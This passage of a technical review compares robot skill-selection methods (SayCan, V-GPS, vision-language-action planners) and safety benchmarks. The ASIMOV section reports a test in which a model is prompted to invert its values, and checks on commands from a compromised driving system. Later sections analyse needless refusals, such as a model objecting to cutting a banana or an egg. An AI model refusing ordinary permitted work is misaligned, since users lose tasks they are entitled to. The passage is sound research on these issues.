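Lota-Bench is the closest to SayCan because it picks skills greedily from a fixed list, although it has no learned feasibility scores. It refused no requests with the larger model but refused 11% of the detailed requests with the smaller Llama 3 8B, so its design doesn't fully explain the lack of refusals. ReAct refused the most, which Yin and colleagues attribute to the reasoning it writes before acting.

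The abstract requests came in four wordings, ranging from a specific act, such as putting eggs in a microwave and turning it on, to the general phrase "causing harm to property". ReAct refused 19% of the most specific wordings and 48% of the most general. GPT-4 apparently recognises danger more readily when the request mentions it explicitly. This is a disadvantage for a selector like SayCan's, whose labels all describe specific acts.

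A planner can also appear safe because it is bad at planning. CoELA reached only 16% of the dangerous goals while refusing none of the requests, but it also completed just 4% of the long tasks. Yin and colleagues tried to separate caution from incompetence by comparing each planner's success on safe and hazardous tasks of similar difficulty:

success on hazardous tasks = θ × (1 − α)

Here θ is the success rate on safe tasks, and α is the chance that the planner notices the danger and fails on purpose. Both rates exclude refused tasks. If a planner succeeds at 70% of the safe tasks and 60% of the hazardous ones, then under the formula the ten-point difference counts as caution, and α is about 0.14. The formula holds only if the safe and hazardous tasks are equally hard and ability and caution are independent. Even so, refusals and deliberate failures together made up no more than about a quarter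 of the hazardous tasks for any planner, and ordinary planning failures were more common.

A more able planner can therefore do more harm. Lota-Bench reached 45% of dangerous goals with Qwen2-7B, 54% with Llama 3 8B and 60% with GPT-4, and the models ranked in the same order on safe tasks. The better wiping policy had the same effect in the power strip example.

Changing the language model had little effect on refusals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, did much better on the long tasks but only slightly better on the detailed and abstract ones. No models from 2026 were tested, so current refusal rates may be higher. Yin and colleagues found that the planner's design mattered more than the choice of model, except on the long tasks.

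Better planning reduced side effects. When Yin and colleagues added ReAct's reasoning, Lota-Bench's skill list and a description of the scene to ProgPrompt, the share of long tasks that it completed safely rose from 50% to 84%. The share of detailed hazardous tasks that it refused or deliberately failed hardly changed, going from 25% to 23%. A planner with more information about its actions is more likely to avoid side effects, but that information doesn't make it more likely to refuse a request to break something.

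### What models know when someone asks them

Yin and colleagues did not tell their planners to look for danger. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) used a set of tests called ASIMOV and found that models do much better when asked about danger directly.

1. Gemini 1.5 Pro looks at a photograph of an ordinary home or office and proposes a change that would add danger, such as a small child standing next to the robot.
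2. An image generator makes the change.
3. Gemini writes several situations to go with the new image, along with good, neutral and harmful instructions for each. It also writes rules that would prevent the harm.
4. People vote on which instructions are undesirable.

The situations matter because they can change whether an act is right. A robot demolishing a wooden structure can reasonably grasp a chainsaw to cut a table leg, but a robot butler clearing the dining table should not. A second part of ASIMOV turns injury reports from American hospitals into questions, such as whether a school caretaker should leave a freshly mopped corridor without warning signs.

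Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched the human labels 83.6% of the time when the prompt asked only whether an instruction was undesirable. Sermanet and colleagues then added a *constitution*, a list of written rules, to the prompt and asked whether the instruction broke any of them. In a further test, they prompted the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still obey the constitution, to see how much protection the rules give when the model is compromised.

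| Rules in the prompt | Agreement with people | Agreement after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| none | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% |

A language model writes the amendments by generating a case where a rule gives the wrong answer, then rewriting the rule to cover it. For example, a law that a robot may never injure a human would rule out life-saving surgery, so the amended law refers to minimising harm.

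With a well-behaved model, even the longest constitution added only about four points, and some of that gain may come from the change of question, because "undesirable" is vaguer than "breaks a rule". The rules made much more difference after the swap. Specific rules leave less to the model's judgement, so a ban on leaving a fenced area has the same meaning even if the model has bad values. But the longest list has almost 300,000 characters, which is a lot for a robot to process before every step. The 32-rule version does nearly as well at about a twenty-fourth of the length.

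Google's earlier system AutoRT also had a language model check its own proposals against rules that people wrote by hand. Sermanet and colleagues argue that handwritten rules leave out rare hazards. Their results don't fully settle the point, because Asimov's three laws came within three points of the best generated list of rules when nobody had tampered with the model.

These figures may also overstate how well the model would do at the power strip. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that many instructions in the main set can be judged from the text alone, like one to grab a chainsaw and swing it around. They collected by hand another 159 instructions that can't be judged without the image, such as "place finger under this". A robot's skill labels are more like these.

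GPT-4 Turbo's judgments on the hospital questions agreed with people's 91% of the time, while planners running on GPT-4 refused at most 10% of SafeAgentBench's detailed hazards. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but one likely reason for the gap is that nobody asked the planners about danger. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a similar result from a benchmark with 1,350 hazardous tasks that grades perception, planning and execution separately. Many of the systems perceived the hazard but didn't plan around it. This is a good reason to ask a model about danger at each step instead of relying on the language score to account for it.

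### Using a model's judgement as the harm score

Sermanet and colleagues also asked Gemini whether an instruction broke the constitution, and converted the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False" into a calibrated violation score that a selector could use. When a person pointed a camera at a knife and a banana and asked to use one on the other, the score was 0%. It was 92% when a hand replaced the banana.

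Subtracting the violation score from 1 gives a harm score of 0.08 for the hand. If the model were equally confident about the power strip, wiping would score 0.475 × 0.08 = 0.038, and multiplying alone would be enough to make the robot warn the user. Multiplication fails when the model is less confident, so a limit is most useful in those cases. But the violation score measures the model's confidence that a rule applies, so a trivial breach can score as high as a serious one.

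In another session of the same demonstration, the model needlessly objected to cutting a banana because a rule protected fragile items. It also refused to cut an egg because an egg is a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues treat the egg refusal as a moral disagreement rather than a plain error.

They also tried the check on seven harmful commands from a compromised driving system, including running into a pedestrian and ignoring a stop sign. A second copy of the model inspected each command along with the camera images. It caught five without rules or extra prompting, and all seven when it also had to reason step by step and the prompt reminded it that the situation was real. But every command was harmful, so a check that rejected everything would also have caught all seven.

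### The cost of needless refusals

Yin and colleagues tried much the same thing on a household planner. Before each step, GPT-4 read the task, the steps so far and the next step, and rated the next step "safe" or "unsafe". An "unsafe" rating ended the run. The filter stopped some of the detailed hazards, but it also rejected a substantial number of safe tasks, which the paper plots without stating a rate. It made almost no difference on the long tasks. This fits the tap example, where each step looks harmless and the danger comes from a missing step.

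The filter's errors add up because it checks every step. If it wrongly flags 5% of safe steps and the errors are independent, it would end about a third of harmless eight-step plans early (1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%).

Most alarms will also be false if danger is rare. Suppose five steps in 1,000 are dangerous and the filter catches 90% of those. It raises about 4.5 correct alarms and, at the same 5% error rate, about 50 false ones. ASIMOV's accuracy figures don't show this, because they count a missed danger and a needless refusal as equal errors. A designer needs a separate rate for each, and needs to measure needless refusals on the ordinary requests the robot will mostly get.

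Some false alarms are avoidable. The robot can check the request once at the start, which is enough to catch someone asking it to heat a phone on the stove. It can then check individual steps against the constitution only when a skill could plausibly hurt someone or break something, which driving across an empty floor is unlikely to do. To catch a tap left running, the software can check the whole plan before the first step for anything the robot turns on but never turns off.

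The robot can also refer an alarm to a person instead of ending the task. At the power strip, this takes the user a few seconds. But with eleven false alarms for every real one, the user may soon approve every flagged skill without looking, and the check would then prevent no harm. Lowering the false alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would leave about one false alarm for every real one.

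## Testing the selector and comparing it with the alternatives

If the user never gets the sponge, the language model may have misread the request, a feasibility score may have been wrong, or the gripper may have slipped. The designer can't tell which of these to fix from a single success rate for the whole robot. The following test could separate them.

1. Write down the requests, the starting state for each and the conditions for success before running anything. Include some requests whose right first step depends on the starting state.
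2. Rate every run twice, once for whether the robot chose the right skills and once for whether it completed the request.
3. Repeat the requests without the affordance scores, then without the language scores.
4. Repeat them with each score in turn replaced by a perfect one, which someone who knows the right answer can supply.
5. For every failure, find the first wrong step and record its cause.

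Ahn and colleagues had three people judge each plan and counted it as correct if two of them agreed that it could fulfill the request. Three people also watched each run and judged whether the robot had fulfilled the request. Neither these judgments nor the success labels used in training cover damage, but the same raters could answer a separate question about damage.

The last step of the procedure is difficult because two modest errors can combine to change the robot's choice. In the spilled-coke example, if "find a sponge" gets 0.20 on language and 0.55 on affordance, its product of 0.11 is below the coke can's 0.12, but correcting either score alone would put it first. Such cases are best recorded as joint errors.

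### SayCan's results by kind of request

Ahn and colleagues divided their 101 requests into seven groups. This table converts their percentages, with PaLM as the language model, into counts.

| Kind of request | Requests | Mock kitchen: right plan | Mock kitchen: completed | Real kitchen: right plan | Real kitchen: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| needs one skill | 15 | 15 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
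| general terms for objects or places | 15 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| varied verbs | 15 | 15 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| steps spelled out | 15 | 14 | 13 | 14 | 7 |
| depends on the current state | 11 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| collected from the public and office staff | 15 | 13 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| long | 15 | 11 | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| all | 101 | 85 | 75 | 80 | 59 |

The totals for the mock kitchen match the published 84% and 74%. For the real kitchen, the counts give 79% and 58%, while the published figures are 81% and 60%. Both published figures would fit a total of 99 requests instead of 101, but the difference is too small to affect any conclusion.

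Chance matters more because there were only 101 requests. In the mock kitchen, the 95% confidence intervals are 76% to 90% for plans and 65% to 82% for completed requests. In the real kitchen, the intervals calculated from the counts are 70% to 86% for plans and 49% to 68% for completed requests. The results are compatible with no loss of planning ability in the real kitchen. The fall in completed requests is probably real, but it could be anywhere from 3 to 29 percentage points.

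Even these intervals are too narrow, because they are calculated as if the requests were independent. The 15 one-skill requests cover only picking up the coke can, putting it down and going to the table, with five wordings for each skill. One of the spelled-out requests appears twice. Some requests also closely resemble the worked examples in the prompt. One test request is to let go of the coke can, and the prompt includes an example of letting go of a banana. Planning success could be lower for requests that people phrase in less familiar ways.

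Two of the groups give a rough idea of how much the results vary. The spelled-out requests reword the requests with varied verbs, so "throw away the apple" becomes "pick up the apple and move it to the trash". In the real kitchen, the robot planned 14 of 15 correctly in both groups, but it completed 11 of the requests with varied verbs and only 7 of the spelled-out ones. The user's wording can't explain this gap, because the policies receive only the labels of the chosen skills. Chance probably explains much of it, along with small differences in the objects and their positions. The fall from 13 to 7 completed spelled-out requests between the two kitchens may therefore exaggerate how much worse the skills had become.

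If every completed request had a correct plan, the robot carried out 88% of its correct plans in the mock kitchen (75 of 85) and 74% in the real one (59 of 80). In a later kitchen test by Huang and colleagues, SayCan planned correctly for 85% of the requests that named their object, but completed only 57% of those requests. A perfect selector would have raised completion to about 67% if the robot had failed to carry out the extra plans as often as the other correct ones, and any further gain would have required better skills.

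### How much the affordance scores add

In the mock kitchen, multiplying the two scores gave the right plan 84% of the time, compared with 67% without the affordance scores, a difference of 17 points (interval 5 to 28). Letting the model write each step freely and matching it to the nearest skill name gave 74%. That difference is 10 points (interval −1 to 21), so the advantage of multiplying the scores over this alternative could be chance.

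Every method had the same requests, so a paired comparison would be more precise, but it needs a count of how many requests each method alone got right. If SayCan alone was right 15 times and free writing alone 5 times, a gap this uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If the counts were 20 and 10, it would arise about 10% of the time, although the overall difference is still ten requests. Test reports should therefore include the result for each request as well as the totals. Without pairing, a test would need about 250 requests per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 84% and 74%.

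The affordance scores helped most on the 11 requests whose correct plan depends on the current state. The robot planned 7 of these correctly with the scores and 2 without them. In four of the 11, the user asks the robot to put the coke can down on the far counter. The robot starts beside the user, at the table, at the table holding the can, or at the far counter holding the can. A selector that reads only the words makes the same plan all four times, and no single plan works for more than two of these starting states.

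With only 11 requests, the confidence intervals are wide, at 35% to 85% with the affordance scores and 5% to 48% without them. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time. The explanation for the difference is convincing, though, and Ahn and colleagues got the same result when they replaced PaLM with FLAN, with 7 successes using the scores and 2 without them. On the spelled-out requests, PaLM planned equally well with and without the scores.

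The overall gain therefore depends on the mix of requests. On the 90 requests that don't depend on the state, plan success was 87% with affordance scores and 73% without, a gap of about 13 points. If half of all requests depended on the state, the same rates would give 75% and 46%, a gap of 29 points. A robot that always starts from its charging station with an empty gripper will gain less from the affordance scores than one that people interrupt and redirect.

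### "Nearly doubles" and the choice of language model

Ahn and colleagues write that grounding through affordances "nearly doubles" performance over the ungrounded baselines. Whether that is right depends on the language model.

| How the robot chose skills | Right plans, FLAN | Right plans, PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| language and affordance scores | 70% | 84% |
| language score alone | 38% | 67% |
| free writing, matched to skill names | 43% | 74% |

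With FLAN, which the first version of the paper used, the affordance scores multiplied the success rate by 1.8, so "nearly doubles" is a fair description. With PaLM, they multiplied it by only 1.25. The 84% comes from the PaLM experiment, so quoting it alongside "nearly doubles" combines results from two experiments.

With FLAN, the weaker model, good plans depended on the affordance scores even for simple requests. On the spelled-out ones, FLAN's language scores alone gave 3 correct plans out of 15, while multiplying them by the affordance scores gave 15. The affordance scores probably kept the skills in order by making "pick up the apple" unlikely to be chosen before the robot had reached the apple. PaLM mostly got the order right without them.

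This suggests that a better language model reduces the need for feasibility scores, but only when the request alone determines the answer. On the state-dependent requests, PaLM's language scores did no better than FLAN's, because neither model received information about the state.

A larger model doesn't always help much. When PaLM wrote plans freely, without affordance scores, the 540-billion-parameter version planned 74% of requests correctly, the 62-billion version 72% and the 8-billion version 38%. Testing only the largest model would not have shown that one about a ninth of its size did almost as well.

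Letting the language model write steps freely can lose information when software matches each step to a skill name. Ahn and colleagues describe a user who has just worked out and asks for a drink and a snack. The language model wrote "find a drink", which is reasonable, but the software matched this to the closest skill name, "find a coke can". The software compared only the written step with the skill names, so it missed the hint that the drink should be healthy. Having the language model score the skill names avoids this because the whole request stays in the prompt.

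### Which part causes the failures

Ahn and colleagues attribute 65% of SayCan's errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance scores. They report this split with the FLAN results and again with PaLM's 84% success rate. But PaLM failed only 16 times in the mock kitchen, and 65% doesn't match any whole number of those failures, since ten would be 63% and eleven would be 69%. The split may come from the FLAN tests, or it may pool PaLM's results from both kitchens, where 24 of 37 failures would be 65%. In any case, it is based on a few dozen failures at most.

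The team's text-only simulator is roughly a test with perfect feasibility scores, and the selector still failed there on 12% of 50 requests. In the mock kitchen, planning failed on 16% of requests, and 65% of those failures, or about 10% of requests, were attributed to the language model. The requests were different, so the similar rates could be a coincidence, but both suggest that perfect feasibility scores would have left most of SayCan's planning errors in place.

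Hazra and colleagues tested the opposite replacement, swapping the language model that suggests candidate actions for a perfect proposer, which always offered the right action and two random wrong ones. The table shows how many plans out of 100 succeeded when the planner chose one action at a time.

| Task | Language and feasibility: Vicuna | Language and feasibility: perfect proposer | With payoff: Vicuna | With payoff: perfect proposer |
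|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 48 | 88 | 50 | 92 |
| blocks in bowls | 52 | 70 | 54 | 75 |
| BabyAI | 81 | 90 | 88 | 92 |
| VirtualHome | 49 | 60 | 52 | 64 |

The perfect proposer removed 40 of the 52 failures (77%) in the Tower of Hanoi, but 11 of 51 (22%) in VirtualHome. The causes of failure therefore vary widely between tasks, and a designer shouldn't assume that SayCan's split of 65% to 35% applies to another robot.

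The household result also shows that good suggestions aren't enough, since 40 of 100 plans failed even though the right action was on the list at every step. Household plans average about six actions, so the planner must have chosen correctly at about 92% of steps (0.92⁶ ≈ 0.61), compared with 33% for a random guess among three actions.

The perfect proposer probably makes the rest of the planner seem more accurate than it is. Vicuna usually supplied six candidates, and its mistakes were presumably more plausible than random actions, which makes them harder to reject using the feasibility and payoff scores. A stricter test would add the right action to Vicuna's own list and keep its wrong suggestions. Hazra and colleagues describe the improvements as 16% to 84%, but the two BabyAI comparisons in their table work out to 11% and 5%.

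### Policies that act on the whole request

The most direct alternative to a selector is a policy that takes the user's request and moves the robot. Ahn and colleagues tried this with the imitation policy that carried out SayCan's picking skills. The policy completed none of the 101 requests when it received them unchanged. When the software first replaced each request with the most similar skill name, the policy completed 9, all of which required only one skill.

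This shows that the kitchen robot needed some kind of planner, but the policy without one was easy to beat. It had learned from short labels such as "pick up the apple", so a sentence about a spilled drink was unlike anything in its training, and a single skill can't complete a request that needs four.

Huang and colleagues made a fairer comparison in a simulated tabletop task. They trained CLIPort, a policy that uses an overhead view of the table to select where to pick up an object and where to put it, on either single-step commands or whole requests. In the planning methods, a language model broke the request into steps and a CLIPort policy carried them out. They ran each method 20 times per task.

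| Task | CLIPort, trained on single steps | CLIPort, trained on whole requests | Language model plans, no feasibility | Grounded Decoding, greedy | Grounded Decoding, beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| letters, familiar requests | 7% | 40% | 20% | 43% | 57% |
| blocks and bowls, familiar requests | 2% | 62% | 35% | 60% | 77% |
| letters, new requests | 6% | 10% | 19% | 37% | 41% |
| blocks and bowls, new requests | 6% | 10% | 28% | 44% | 50% |

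On familiar requests, the policy trained on whole requests did about as well as Grounded Decoding with greedy search, and much better than a language model planning without feasibility scores. On new requests, the policy's success rate fell to 10%, while Grounded Decoding kept much of its success rate. So a planner isn't necessarily better for a robot that repeats a few known jobs, provided the team can collect demonstrations of them. A planner helps when users ask for new combinations of steps the robot already knows.

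The results in the simulated maze are similar. On the hardest tasks, a single policy trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 6% of the time. Another learned policy, which chose among short skills, reached 31%, and a language model choosing skills without feasibility scores reached 54%. Multiplying by the feasibility scores raised this by 24 points, to 78%, with greedy decoding. Most of the improvement over the single policy therefore came from dividing the task into skills and using a language model to order them.

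These policies were much smaller than the vision-language-action models of 2025 and 2026 and were trained on far less varied data. The results are good evidence about how these policies generalised, but they don't show that a newer model would fail in the same way.

### Planners that see the room

Another alternative keeps the separate skills but gives the planner a camera image. Google's PaLM-E, an early example from 2023, took images and text as input and wrote the next step as text, which separate policies carried out. Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, has a similar role. It interprets camera images, makes a plan, and can send instructions to a vision-language-action model that moves the robot.

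Such a planner should do better than SayCan's language model on the state-dependent requests, since it can detect that the gripper already holds the can. It could also detect that the can is empty or that the sponge lies next to a live cable, conditions that neither of SayCan's scores measures.

Seeing an object isn't enough to determine whether the robot can handle it, though. Huang and colleagues give the example of an object in view but out of the arm's reach. They argue that models of images and text can't supply general feasibility scores unless their training includes data from that robot. A planner could learn from pictures that people pick up wet bottles, but it would need the robot's own record to learn that a particular gripper drops them half the time.

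A designer could therefore multiply the newer planner's score by a learned affordance score. But this method requires that the planner's score not depend on the scene, and the score of a planner with a camera does. Suppose a sponge is half hidden, so the robot can grasp it only half the time.

| Planner | Skill label | Planner's score | Affordance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reads text only | pick up the sponge | 0.40 | 0.50 | **0.20** |
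| reads text only | find a sponge | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.135 |
| also sees the image | pick up the sponge | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| also sees the image | find a sponge | 0.15 | 0.90 | **0.135** |

The planner that receives the image has already halved its score for picking up the sponge because the sponge is hard to reach. Multiplying by the affordance score of 0.50 penalises the same obstacle again, so the robot drives off to look for a sponge even though one is in front of it. The designer could prompt the planner to score usefulness on the assumption that the skill succeeds, give the affordance score a smaller weight β, or use the affordance score only as a filter. The designer would need to compare these options on the robot's own test requests to find out which works best.

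A like-for-like comparison would keep the robot, skills and requests the same and change only the selector. It would test three selectors: the product of SayCan's two scores, a planner that takes an image of the room as input and picks from the same list of skills, and that planner combined with the affordance scores. Ahn and colleagues and Huang and colleagues tested only language models that take text input, so their results don't show how the product compares with a current planner that also uses images. Comparing their success rates with those of a newer robot wouldn't show this either, because the skills, objects and rooms would all be different.

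A vision-language-action model that handles the whole request itself is even harder to compare, because it replaces the skills as well as the selector. If it completes more requests, that may be because it grips objects better. One way to separate the two effects is to have the same model carry out the skill labels SayCan chooses. If it completes 80% of requests with the selector and 60% without it, the selector adds 20 percentage points. Such a model may not produce a written plan, so raters would have to judge its choices from video.

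### Ranking movements instead of skills

A value function can also help a policy that controls the robot's movements directly. *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) presents V-GPS, which uses a value function to choose among several movements proposed by a policy. These are small arm movements, whereas SayCan uses value functions to help choose a whole skill, such as picking up a sponge.

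The team watched Octo, an openly available robot policy, fail in ways that a better choice of skill wouldn't have prevented. It gripped a slippery plastic pepper badly, let go of a mushroom before reaching the cloth, and held on to a piece of sushi until it fell outside the pot. V-GPS is meant to avoid such failures by repeating the following steps until the task ends.

1. The policy looks at the camera image and the instruction and proposes K movements.
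2. The value function gives each movement a score Q, based on the image, the instruction and the movement.
3. The software picks the movement with the highest score, or draws one at random with better movements more likely.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the camera takes a new image.

For the random draw, movement i has the probability

exp(Qᵢ / β) / [exp(Q₁ / β) + … + exp(Q_K / β)]

where β is a temperature, unrelated to the weight β on SayCan's affordance score. As it approaches zero, the software always takes the movement with the highest value. When it is very large, every proposal is equally likely and the robot follows its original policy.

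This is closely related to SayCan's product. A movement that the policy favours appears more often among the K proposals, so with many proposals the chance of choosing a movement a becomes proportional to

(policy's probability of a) × exp(Q(a) / β)

Suppose eight of ten proposals aim for the middle of the sponge, with a value of 0.6, and two aim for its edge, with a value of 0.7. Always choosing the highest-value proposal selects the edge. Sampling at a temperature of 0.1 selects the edge about 40% of the time, because the policy proposes the middle more often. Sampling at a high temperature selects the edge about 20% of the time.

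The value differs from an affordance score. Nakamoto and colleagues trained it on recorded demonstrations and marked the last three steps of each as successful. Rewards of 0 for those steps and −1 for all others worked better than rewards of 1 and 0. With the better rewards, the value is roughly the negative of the time left until the task is done, with later steps counting for less. This works for ranking movements because adding the same constant to every value doesn't change the formula's result. It wouldn't work in SayCan's product, which needs a probability between 0 and 1. The value also depends on the whole instruction, so it includes relevance as well as feasibility.

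Nakamoto and colleagues trained one value function on about 175,000 demonstrations from two kinds of robot and used it with five policies, including Octo and OpenVLA. They report that it improved all five across 12 simulated and real tasks, with a gain of 82% in the real tasks. The gain is presumably relative, so a policy that succeeded 30% of the time would rise to about 55%. The study compares policies with and without the value function, so it is good evidence that ranking movements helps. It doesn't compare the value function with a skill selector, because every task came with a short instruction, such as putting a mushroom on a cloth.

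V-GPS can choose only among the movements the policy proposes. If the robot is told to "pick up the sponge" and the counter holds only a folded cloth, the policy may propose only movements toward the cloth, and the value function will choose the best of them even though the cloth is the wrong object. A robot could use both methods, with SayCan's product to choose the skill and V-GPS to improve the movements within it. The affordance score would then need to be recalibrated for the improved policy.

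### What separate scores offer and what they cost

Because the two scores are separate, a designer can see which one determined each step. Ahn and colleagues describe a request for two sodas in which the language model might have ended the plan after the first can, but the affordance scores kept the plan going. In another run, a nine-step plan nearly stopped at step five. Both runs count as ordinary successes in a table of success rates, but a log of the two scores shows how narrow the margin was, so the designer can find weak points before they cause failures.

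Such a log explains only part of a decision. A reader can see that "pick up the sponge" had an affordance score of 0.70 without learning that the network mistook a cloth for a sponge. A planner that writes out its reasoning may be easier to follow, but the reasons it writes may not be the ones that produced its choice. With two numeric scores, anyone can repeat the multiplication and check which skill the robot would have chosen if one score had been different.

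The designer can also replace one part and keep the other. Replacing FLAN with PaLM raised the share of completed requests in the mock kitchen from 61% to 74% without any new robot training. V-GPS allows similar swaps at the level of movements, since it needs only the movements a policy proposes, not its weights. A team that uses one model for everything may have to retrain or replace the whole model to fix a single fault, then repeat every test because the change could affect skills that used to work.

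The parts aren't completely interchangeable, because a new language model or gripper can make the thresholds and calibration out of date. After either change, the team has to rerun at least the state-dependent and long requests, where SayCan's selector made 8 of its 16 planning errors in the mock kitchen.

The main drawback is that someone has to build and maintain a feasibility score for every skill. Training the score for just one family of skills, picking things up, used 16 of Google's AI chips and thousands of ordinary processors.

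The skill labels also limit what information the planner can pass to the policy. If a user asks for the dry sponge and there are two on the counter, the selector can choose only "pick up the sponge", and the policy may grasp the wet one. A vision-language-action model that receives the whole request at least has the word "dry" and an image of both sponges. To give SayCan the same ability, the designer would have to add a skill for dry sponges, with its own label and a value function that can distinguish wet from dry.
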